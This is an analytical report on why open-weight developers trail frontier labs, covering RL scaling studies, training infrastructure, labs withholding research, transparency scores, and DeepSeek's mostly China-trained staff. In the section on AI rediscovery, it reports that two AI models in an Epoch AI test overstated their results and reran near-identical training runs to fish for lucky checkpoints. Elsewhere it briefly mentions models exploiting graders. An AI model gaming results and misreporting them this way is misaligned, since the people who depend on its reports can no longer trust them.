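Finding out whether a setting matters in a long training run takes much more compute than learning that the setting exists. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 Nvidia GB200 GPU-hours to compare choices that other teams had published. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours in total, on older and slower chips.

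Most of the work, done largely at Meta, used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues found that progress in a run follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C chip-hours, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which R has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A team can fit the curve to the first half of a run and predict the second. For the longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000.

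The forecast depends heavily on the type of curve fitted. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-curve, fitted to the same data, gave a ceiling of 64.5%, close to where the run levelled off.

The table gives the fitted values for four runs with the final recipe. The last column follows from the formula.

| Run | Hours to half the gain | Ceiling | Share of the gain reached by 16,000 hours |
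|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 0.610 | 97% |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Longer answers (up to 32,768 tokens) | 11,272 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 | 90% |

Large batches and long answers raise the performance a model can eventually reach, but they slow training down. A team with little compute would probably reject both, because its experiments would end before the benefit appeared.

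Other choices also seemed to raise the ceiling when Khatri and colleagues added them to a simple baseline. Doing the model's final calculation in 32-bit precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. CISPO, a loss function that MiniMax had published, also helped a lot. It caps the weight of a token that passes the clipping limit but still lets the model learn from it, whereas ordinary clipping drops the token from the update. How they averaged the loss and scaled advantages mainly affected speed. The scaling choices included GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had proposed removing in its "unbiased" version of the algorithm.

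Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each test. Nearly all the differences in the ceiling disappeared. The variants finished within about 0.02 of each other, the margin of error estimated from three identical runs. They differed mainly in speed. Even the 32-bit calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger one.

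The likely explanation is that several fixes protect against the same faults, so the value of a leaked secret depends on which fixes a team already has. A team with most of a good recipe gains some speed from one more fix, while a team running plain GRPO might gain nine points from it.

Khatri and colleagues assembled ScaleRL entirely from methods that others had published, so by October 2025 the public literature contained enough to build a stable recipe. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) continues this line of work by studying how to allocate the compute spent on sampling answers.

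In one comparison, a recipe labelled "DeepSeek (GRPO)" became unstable after 6,000 hours, but that recipe differs from the one DeepSeek says it used for R1. Khatri and colleagues set ε to 0.2, following what outsiders took DeepSeek's method to be.

### When two programs disagree

The 32-bit calculation helps because RL uses two separate programs. One generates answers as fast as possible, and the other calculates the updates. Both use the same weights, but they round and add numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the generator calculates 0.100 and the trainer 0.103, ρ is 1.03 before any update. These errors can build up over a whole answer. A 0.1% difference per token, always in the same direction, becomes a factor of 2.7 after 1,000 tokens.

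Researchers have proposed many remedies. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) cites work on switching to another 16-bit number format, masking parts of the data, and making both programs route tokens to the same experts.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes the diagnosis behind some of these fixes. It finds that the mismatch grows with noise in the updates as training goes on, rather than being a fixed rounding error. It proposes lowering the learning rate when the average answer suddenly gets longer, which it treats as an early warning. This kept training stable and gave better peak results than the standard statistical correction. The question was still open in September 2026, when *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again examined where the mismatch arises.

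Each remedy is short enough to copy in an afternoon. It is harder to know which one a particular run needs, because a collapse caused by rounding can look much like one caused by too high a learning rate. A lab that had privately worked out how to tell such causes apart would have valuable knowledge.

### Infrastructure

The formula for GRPO fits on one line, but running it takes a large system, which DeepSeek divides into four parts. The first generates answers, the second runs the models that judge them, the third checks answers by rule, and the last updates the weights. Checking is slow because it may involve running code, so DeepSeek does it while the other parts are working. After most stages, the system moves the model it has just used out of the chips' memory to make room for the next.

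Generating answers takes most of the hardware. In a typical run, Khatri and colleagues used 64 of 80 chips to generate answers and 16 to train the model. They found that a streaming design reached a similar performance ceiling much faster than generating and training in turns. In this design, the generators receive new weights as soon as they are ready and continue their half-finished answers. A team with a worse system can therefore get less from the same chips and formula.

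An algorithm that works in one system may not fit another. Khatri and colleagues couldn't use DAPO's method of refilling batches as published, because their software gave each generator a fixed share of the questions. A generator with many useless groups would have kept sampling while the others waited. Although the method was public and simple, using it would have required rebuilding part of their software, so they used a larger batch and threw the useless groups away.

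The credits in *DAPO* also suggest that infrastructure took the most labour, listing 18 people under it, six under the algorithm and seven under the dataset. However, the team built on verl, an open-source RL framework, and released its own additions. An outsider in 2026 can start with working software, so lacking the knowledge built into it probably delays a competent newcomer much less than it would have in January 2025.

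### Judgement during a run

Yu and colleagues describe RL as a system in which small changes to the data or settings can grow into large differences in the result. Even changes they had analysed carefully often had effects they did not expect. They therefore tracked several measures during training, including answer length, reward and entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens). Reward alone was a bad guide because it often had little to do with accuracy on new problems.

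Some of this experience gets written down as rules. Khatri and colleagues report that training usually became unstable when the length limit cut off 10–15% of answers, and that this share mostly stayed below 5% in stable runs of their 8-billion-parameter model. A newcomer can set an automatic alarm using these figures.

Other rules don't transfer so well. Yu and colleagues found that a slow rise in entropy helped their model, but in Khatri and colleagues' experiments entropy fell in every run, and two runs with nearly identical entropy reached quite different scores. The published setting for another loss function, GSPO, also failed for Khatri and colleagues, who had to make it about ten times larger. Some GSPO runs still collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint worked for the small model but not the large one, and they looked for a bug but didn't find one.

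DeepSeek made decisions of this kind too. It doubled R1-Zero's maximum answer length after 8,200 steps, and accuracy jumped. In the last stage of R1, it used rewards based on human preferences only during the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training taught the model to exploit the grader. *DeepSeek-R1* shows an example where the reward keeps rising while performance on programming contests falls. The paper also names three researchers who oversaw the final training phase and monitored its progress.

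This is the best evidence for tacit knowledge in the R1 case, but it is limited. Collins's laser builders failed without personal contact, whereas the ByteDance and Tsinghua team beat DeepSeek's score in eight weeks, mostly with changes that take a few lines of code. The team may have heard things informally, and it already had strong RL engineers and plenty of chips. Even so, it seems to have been held back more by the details DeepSeek kept secret than by any lack of judgement.

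### Tasks without an answer key

All of this concerns problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics. Even for these problems, building the grader takes work. Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. For example, if a problem's answer was 11 − 2√6, the new version asked for 11 + 2 + 6, or 19. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

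For programming contests, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems whose official tests were not public. It had an older model write programs to generate test inputs, used correct submissions to remove faulty tests, and kept tests that exposed mistakes in incorrect submissions. The formula includes none of these steps, although a model trained with bad tests would learn to pass them.

Frontier labs now also train models on long agent tasks, in which the model uses tools, changes files and may work for hours before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Training on these tasks requires an environment, which consists of the task, the tools and the grader. R1 had little training of this kind. DeepSeek said it had not used large-scale RL much on software engineering tasks because testing took so long. R1 scored 49.2% on a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with V3's 42.0%, whereas its 79.8%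 on AIME 2024 was about twice V3's score.

If testing one repair took ten minutes, a round of 8,192 attempts would need about 1,365 machine-hours of testing before the model could learn from it. An engineer would have to run thousands of isolated copies of the software, recover the ones that crash, and stop the model from tampering with the tests. Knowing how to do this is mostly embodied and collective knowledge, so learning a one-line secret would help little.

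The public literature on environments is large. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) covers more than 200 milestone papers and 1,983 others. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with over 300 references, cites methods that generate environments automatically and adjust their difficulty to the model. But readers can learn little from this literature about which tasks OpenAI or Anthropic trains on, how it grades them or which ones improved its models. Khatri and colleagues left agent tasks to future work, so no comparable public study shows which choices raise the performance ceiling for those tasks.

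Distillation is unlikely to make up for this entirely, since Epoch AI expects followers to need their own environments. The labs also treat the methods as valuable, and xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI includes claims about RL secrets.

Training an agent to match a frontier lab's would therefore probably take at least the eight weeks it took to match DeepSeek's score. Yu and colleagues had the formula, the same base model and a published score to aim for, and a program could grade each answer almost at once. A developer trying to match a frontier lab's coding agent also has published scores to aim for, but it lacks the formula and the base model, and its graders are slower and easier to exploit.

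## Google DeepMind's publication delays and the decline of open publication

Frontier labs have largely stopped publishing the methods a developer would need to match their coding agents. They used to publish many details of their work. In 2017, eight researchers at Google described the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They gave the number of layers, the width of each layer and the learning-rate schedule, and linked to their code. Their largest model took three and a half days to train on eight chips, so many outsiders could check the result. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design within a year.

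Labs also shared findings that took a lot of compute to produce. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to arrive at the Chinchilla rule, which it published in 2022. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the share of training text drawn from each of five sources. Few developers of open-weight models now disclose that much about their data.

OpenAI left the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much. He also said that nearly everyone at OpenAI had worked for a long time to produce GPT-4. If so, much of the know-how was collective, and a full report would have helped rivals less than OpenAI feared.

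Google became less open about its research at about the same time. Its 2022 report on PaLM, a language model, gave the number of parameters (540 billion) and the data mixture. Thirteen months later, its report on PaLM 2 left out the size and architecture. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff in February to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products.

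### DeepMind's rules

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the team behind much of the transformer work. Two years later the Financial Times reported that the merged lab, Google DeepMind, had made publishing much harder. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists there, according to Ars Technica's reprint of the story, *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the story's report that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." A former researcher, also quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, thought the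 company had come to care more about products.

Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Only the papers that competitors could exploit matter for the lag, because a paper showing that Gemini does worse than GPT-4 on some test may embarrass Google but doesn't help anyone train a model.

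DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to research and that its teams would still be able to publish under its changing policies. A person close to the company said the changes would spare researchers from spending months on papers that DeepMind would refuse to publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. This is compatible with what the scientists said, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers on biology, weather and robotics while withholding the few that would help a rival train a better language model. The number of papers a lab publishes is therefore a poor measure of how much know-how it shares.

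The rules may also have spread some of the know-how they were meant to protect. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the stricter reviews had contributed to some departures, because researchers depend on publications for their careers. A researcher who leaves for a rival takes knowledge of the unpublished result and the judgement behind it, which is more than a paper would have conveyed.

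DeepMind has since moved further from the research that made it famous. In July 2026, the Financial Times found that Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

Safety documents have been late too. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, and that OpenAI had published Deep Research's model card weeks after launch. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) describes a protest by 60 British lawmakers that August. Late safety documents make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks, but the delays probably have little effect on the lag, because these documents contain little about how to train a model.

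### What the transparency index measures

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of openness, scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

Part of this rise and fall comes from changes in method. In 2024 companies began submitting their own reports to the index. These reports disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 items on average, which accounts for most of the 21-point rise. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the questions and set stricter standards for several of them. It also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14.

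Differences between companies that faced the same harder test are more informative than the average:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Meta's score had already halved before it released its main new model, Muse Spark, without weights in April 2026. Some companies clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for instance, reported its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

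Google's score on the index fell only six points over the period in which its own scientists described a clampdown. The score probably didn't reflect the clampdown because a company can answer many of the index's questions, such as those on labour practices, energy use, usage policies and economic impact, without helping a competitor. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, well below the overall average, even though other developers have learned far more about training from DeepSeek's reports than from anything OpenAI has published recently. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but it isn't a frontier lab, so rivals have less to learn from its disclosures.

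In the index, Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The training data would be especially useful to a rival. The researchers don't expect market forces to make companies more open about many of these subjects.

### Results without methods

Labs still publish many results. They need benchmark scores to sell their models, and they increasingly want to show governments and each other how fast AI is advancing. But a result usually reveals little about the method behind it. The loss after pretraining depends roughly on effective compute, so someone who sees only the loss can't tell whether the developer bought ten times as many chips or became ten times as efficient.

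OpenAI was already publishing selectively in 2023. Its GPT-4 report includes a graph showing that the company had predicted the model's final loss from much smaller training runs, some with a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the graph gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so readers learned that such predictions work at this scale, which is useful, but not how large the run was.

The loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026 works the same way. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. Cotra and Denain find that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. This means the geometric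 mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens grew by about 2% a year until then and 17% a year afterwards.

Raschka calls the release "great and rare transparency" but would like to see the same plot against training compute. That would reveal much more, because a competitor could then separate OpenAI's efficiency gains from its spending on chips. Competitors can't run the test on their own models because the code is private. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that even with the same code, differences in how models divide text into tokens would complicate a comparison.

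The record reveals some strategy. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages of training. This would have been very valuable to a rival allocating its compute in early 2024, but by the time OpenAI disclosed it, everyone had been investing in RL for two years. The more recent figures are more sensitive because they suggest that pretraining is again worth a large investment. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

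On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic could publish its losses without saying how it had achieved them.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic was much less willing to publish details that might explain its progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and saw figures on pretraining, RL and the compute used for each, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic's models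 were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included the analysis of what might slow further progress. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could show other labs how to go faster.

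The redactions suggest that Anthropic has valuable secrets in the strict sense. METR's staff hadn't built the models, yet they could understand the evidence from documents and conversations within eleven weeks. Tacit knowledge wouldn't need redacting, because nobody could have written it into the report. But the redactions don't show how much a rival would gain from the missing information. Anthropic loses very little by removing a figure, so it has reason to remove even one that would probably be of no use to anyone.

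Brinsa reports that METR, in the findings it could publish, confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, whereas METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. METR's estimate deserves more weight than one person's impression, but it is also subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

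### How much of the lag withholding could explain

Frontier labs can read open-weight developers' papers, but those developers get less and less in return. ScaleRL, a paper from a largely Meta-based team, used MiniMax's loss function. Some know-how still passes from frontier labs to open-weight developers, though not always through papers. For example, DeepSeek took the idea of limiting outliers in its expert layers from OpenAI's open-weight models.

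A rough calculation shows how much this imbalance could matter. Suppose followers have as much compute as the leaders, and every efficiency improvement starts at a leading lab and reaches the followers after a fixed delay. If efficiency grows threefold a year and compute fivefold, efficiency contributes log 3 / log 15, or about 41%, of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Each month of delay then adds about 0.41 months to the followers' lag in effective compute. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, each month adds about 0.59 months.

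| Delay before followers have a method | Lag if efficiency grows 3× a year | Lag if efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | 4.9 months | 7.1 months |

A six-month embargo could therefore account for more than half of the four-month lag on public benchmarks, but only if followers waited for the papers, which they often don't. The DAPO team took about eight weeks to match DeepSeek's RL result after R1 came out, and at that speed withholding papers adds only about a month. Assuming that all improvements start at leading labs also makes the estimates too high, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have found many of their own.

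Some secrets last longer than eight weeks. Outsiders still hadn't guessed DeepSeek's unusual clipping value months after R1's release, and a lab may never publish its data mixture. But outsiders matched DeepSeek's score without knowing the clipping value. A secret contributes to the lag only if followers can't find it or a substitute that works about as well.

The history of the lag between open and closed models doesn't establish whether reduced publication widens it. OpenAI stopped describing its methods in March 2023, but sixteen months later Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B had caught up with the best closed model. According to one analysis, the lag has grown since January 2025. The stricter publication rules reported at DeepMind could explain that growth, but increased spending on reinforcement learning over the same period could explain it equally well.

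Withholding papers also didn't keep Google ahead of other closed labs. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. These rivals also published little about their methods, so Google's experience isn't evidence in favour of openness.

### Rediscovery by AI

If AI models could quickly reinvent whatever a lab withholds, secrets would be worth much less. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this by Epoch AI. Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method published in January 2026 in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, a strong existing method and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet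 access.

Sol's method initially appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A follower relying on such research would have to pay for checks by people who could tell a real improvement from a lucky run.

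The test probably underestimates what a determined rival could rediscover. An outside lab had OpenAI's o1 to study, so it knew that long reasoning worked and could see what it looked like. Sol and Fable 5 had no such example of SDPO to study. They also had only about 2% of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero and R1. The test covered a single method, which may have been unusually hard or easy to find.

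Epoch AI's follow-up tests are more relevant to the know-how hypothesis because they separate knowing an idea from making it work. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye also gave the original Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the published result.

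These models therefore needed more than the published method. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that replicating a paper typically exposes underspecified details, which the replicator has to work out by experiment. To that extent, DeepMind's embargo sets its rivals back less than it might seem, since they would have had a lot left to do even with the paper. But Fable 5's failure may reflect its own weaknesses as a researcher, and a good human team might have succeeded with the same text.

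AI has done better in other experiments. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for plain GRPO. But plain GRPO is easy to beat. The DAPO team raised its score by 20 points with a handful of short changes, whereas Epoch AI asked its models to beat a strong baseline. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run a larger experiment in which 18 models made 153 attempts, some lasting eight days, to speed up the training of a small language model. The company is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work in real training runs.

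AI systems that are better at research wouldn't necessarily help followers catch up, because the leading labs have them first. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Anthropic's staff were doing this with an internal model more capable than any that a competitor could pay to use.

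## DeepSeek's researchers and China's domestically trained talent

When a frontier lab doesn't publish how it trains its models, other developers can still hire people who have worked there. DeepSeek seems to have developed R1 without such hires. Most of its researchers trained in China, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

This looks like strong evidence against the idea that frontier know-how transfers only when people move. More precisely, these four claims can't all be true:

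1. Frontier know-how passes only through personal contact with people who already have it.
2. DeepSeek's researchers had almost no contact of this kind with American frontier labs.
3. A team without the know-how falls far behind.
4. DeepSeek did not fall far behind.

DeepSeek is evidence that know-how can also spread, or arise, without personal contact, but only if its team really was isolated and kept up.

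### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, to study the 223 people named as authors on DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex records the institutions that authors list on their papers, which can be used to piece together their careers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published Zegart and Johnston's update, which added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

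| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Of these, only Chinese affiliations | 14 of 28 known | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations had listed only Chinese institutions. In the first study, 53 authors had ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its institutes, far more than to any university. Of the 49 authors with an American affiliation, 31 had it for just one year.

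Not all of these authors are researchers. V3's 197 authors include 30 data annotators and 17 people from business and compliance. A much smaller group led the research. DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to R1, including all four core contributors to the coding model it had published seven months earlier.

Zegart and Johnston dispute the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with untested young people. In early 2025, the 31 DeepSeek authors who were on every paper had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for authors listed on OpenAI's o1 system card. But the median for all DeepSeek authors was lower than OpenAI's.

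The later rise to 681 is weak evidence of experience because it comes partly from DeepSeek's own success. Each citation of the R1 paper counts equally for all of its roughly 200 authors, whether they designed the training or labelled data.

### Mistaken identities

The figures on foreign experience are probably less reliable than they look, because OpenAlex has to separate the papers of people who share a name. This is especially hard with Chinese names, since many different ones have the same spelling in Latin letters.

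The first study's list of American institutions includes Pfizer, a cancer hospital in Houston, a fuel-cell manufacturer and Zero to Three, a charity for babies and toddlers. Most of these entries probably belong to other people with the same names, though a few of DeepSeek's staff may have had unusual careers. Zegart and Johnston also say that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moved repeatedly between China and the United States. Published accounts of Liang's life mention only a degree from Zhejiang University and a career running investment funds in China. Another DeepSeek author, Minghua Zhang, supposedly spent over a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where a well-known atmospheric scientist has the same name.

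The figures for the 31 authors on every paper also suggest errors. The first study counted 31 people on all five of its papers, and the second counted 31 on all seven. Anyone on all seven was also on the first five, so these should be the same people. But 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations in the first study and 10 in the second. Either at least four took up posts abroad in little more than a year, or OpenAlex's records changed.

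If OpenAlex merges a young engineer's record with a foreign professor's, the data will wrongly show that the engineer held a post abroad, so the true share of authors trained in China may well be higher than 53.5%. Liang said in a July 2024 interview that no one on the V2 team had returned from overseas.

When an engineer's record is merged with a professor's, the engineer also gains the professor's citations. The 80 authors with an American affiliation are the most cited group in the June 2026 data, averaging 4,108 citations. The Hoover Institution treats this as a sign that they brought home methods learned in America. Some surely did, but merged records would produce the same pattern even if none had.

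### American experience without frontier experience

Even a correct American affiliation is rarely evidence of contact with a frontier lab. The 49 authors in the first study had ties to 65 American institutions, mostly universities and hospitals. Google is the only one of them that runs a frontier lab, and it appears once, as an author's current affiliation. That author more likely left DeepSeek for Google, or was confused with a namesake, than brought Google's methods to DeepSeek.

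Researchers at American universities can learn a great deal about machine learning, but not how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips, because universities don't have that many.

OpenAlex can also miss the most important contact, because it records only jobs that led to a publication, and frontier labs now publish little about their main models. Someone could work on training at OpenAI for two years without the job appearing in the catalogue. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, where many of China's best-known AI researchers worked early in their careers, would probably count as a Chinese institution. Catalogues of papers also don't record what people tell their former classmates.

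The studies found no sign that DeepSeek relied on veterans of American frontier labs, and they would probably have detected a large group of them. They can't rule out one or two veterans, or a steady flow of informal information from those labs.

### Training people inside the labs

A group of American and British writers visited most of China's leading AI labs in spring 2026, and several of them described how the labs develop their staff.

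Nathan Lambert reports in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects) that a large proportion of the core contributors at all of the labs were still students. Kevin Xu adds in *ChinAI Mood April 26 May 4 2026* (Interconnected, 2026) that most are doing PhDs and that their internships last one or two years. They have the same access to data, chips and internal systems as full-time employees. Most went to Chinese universities and have never studied abroad. By contrast, Lambert says that OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships, and that interns at Google worry about being kept away from important work.

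The labs told Xu that they don't consider professors or experienced industry researchers a good source of talent, because the field is so new and changes so quickly. Universities are willing to send their students to the labs because they don't have enough compute for the students to test their ideas.

Newcomers at DeepSeek learn from people who already have the skill, as in Collins's laser laboratories, but those experienced people had been training language models for only a few years. According to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, Liang decided to start hiring language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. DeepSeek released R1 just over two years later. DeepSeek had some advantages, since its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, already ran clusters with thousands of chips. But if two years of practice was enough for a team to build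 R1, tacit knowledge is a fairly small barrier for a well-equipped beginner.

Lambert also thinks Chinese labs benefit from less rivalry over credit. Building a model means combining hundreds of small improvements, and some good ideas have to be dropped because they don't fit. He has heard of labs paying off a top researcher who complained that an idea was left out. Chinese researchers seemed to him more willing to do unglamorous work for the sake of the final model.

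A commenter on Interconnects who said they worked at one of these labs disagreed. Rivalry between Chinese labs "is real", the commenter wrote, but people didn't want to show it to a visitor. The commenter agreed that China's engineering culture helps labs move quickly but doubted it would be enough to build superintelligence.

The anonymous commenter's point about visitors is plausible. Lingua Sinica also warns that the group met only a few people at each company, all doing their best to make a good impression. A short visit reveals little about office politics, but it provides better evidence of whether students work on the main models, because hosts have little reason to invent that and several labs described the same arrangement.

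### Environments and chips

The visitors also learned that Chinese labs build more of their training material themselves. Lambert had heard that American labs pay over $10 million for a single RL environment, and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. Researchers in China told him that the environments sold locally were often poor, so they spent significant time making their own. ByteDance and Alibaba also have their own data-labelling teams.

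Making environments in house is slow, but it probably teaches researchers things a lab can't learn by buying environments. Someone who has written a hundred graders has seen many of the ways a model can score well without doing the task. This experience could partly compensate for a smaller data budget, though nobody has measured how much.

When the visitors asked what was limiting progress, the labs named Nvidia chips. Xu reports that some labs divide chips among research, pretraining and later training in a ratio of 3:1:1. Others said they devote about half of their compute to research. The hosts at one lab were visibly astonished when the visitors told them roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher.

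Chinese labs' complaints about American export controls fit Epoch AI's figures on spending, though the labs have an obvious motive for blaming the controls. A chip shortage would also slow the growth of know-how, because researchers would run fewer experiments and get less practice.

### Returnees from American frontier labs

Some researchers in China did learn their trade at American frontier labs. Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google, where he was lead author on a 2016 paper about its neural translation system. In early 2025 he joined ByteDance to lead fundamental research at Seed, its AI model division. Yao Shunyu worked on agents at OpenAI before moving to Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

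Neither Wu nor Yao accounts for R1, because both joined companies other than DeepSeek, and Yao moved long after R1's release. Wu is more relevant to DAPO, the RL recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University used to pass DeepSeek's score. He is one of its many authors, but he joined ByteDance shortly before the paper came out, so he probably had little to do with its technical details. Still, the DAPO team had some access to people with frontier experience.

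It is hard to tell how much difference either man has made. Lambert reports that the other Chinese labs all fear ByteDance, but ByteDance was already one of the country's richest developers before Wu arrived. It also keeps its leading models closed, so Wu's work there does little to explain why open-weight models lag. Tencent would be a better test, because its models weren't among China's best when it hired Yao, but it reorganised its AI teams at the same time, so any improvement could have several causes.

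Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, worked with Google Brain researchers during his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2019 they published Transformer-XL, a language model with a few hundred million parameters. That work would have given Yang useful contacts and a good sense of which research problems matter, but no experience of training anything like the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

### Pay, and where Chinese researchers work

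Returnees are a small part of the available talent, partly because American labs pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. DeepSeek pays junior researchers about $100,000 to $200,000 a year (50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, paid 14 times a year). Even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

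Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

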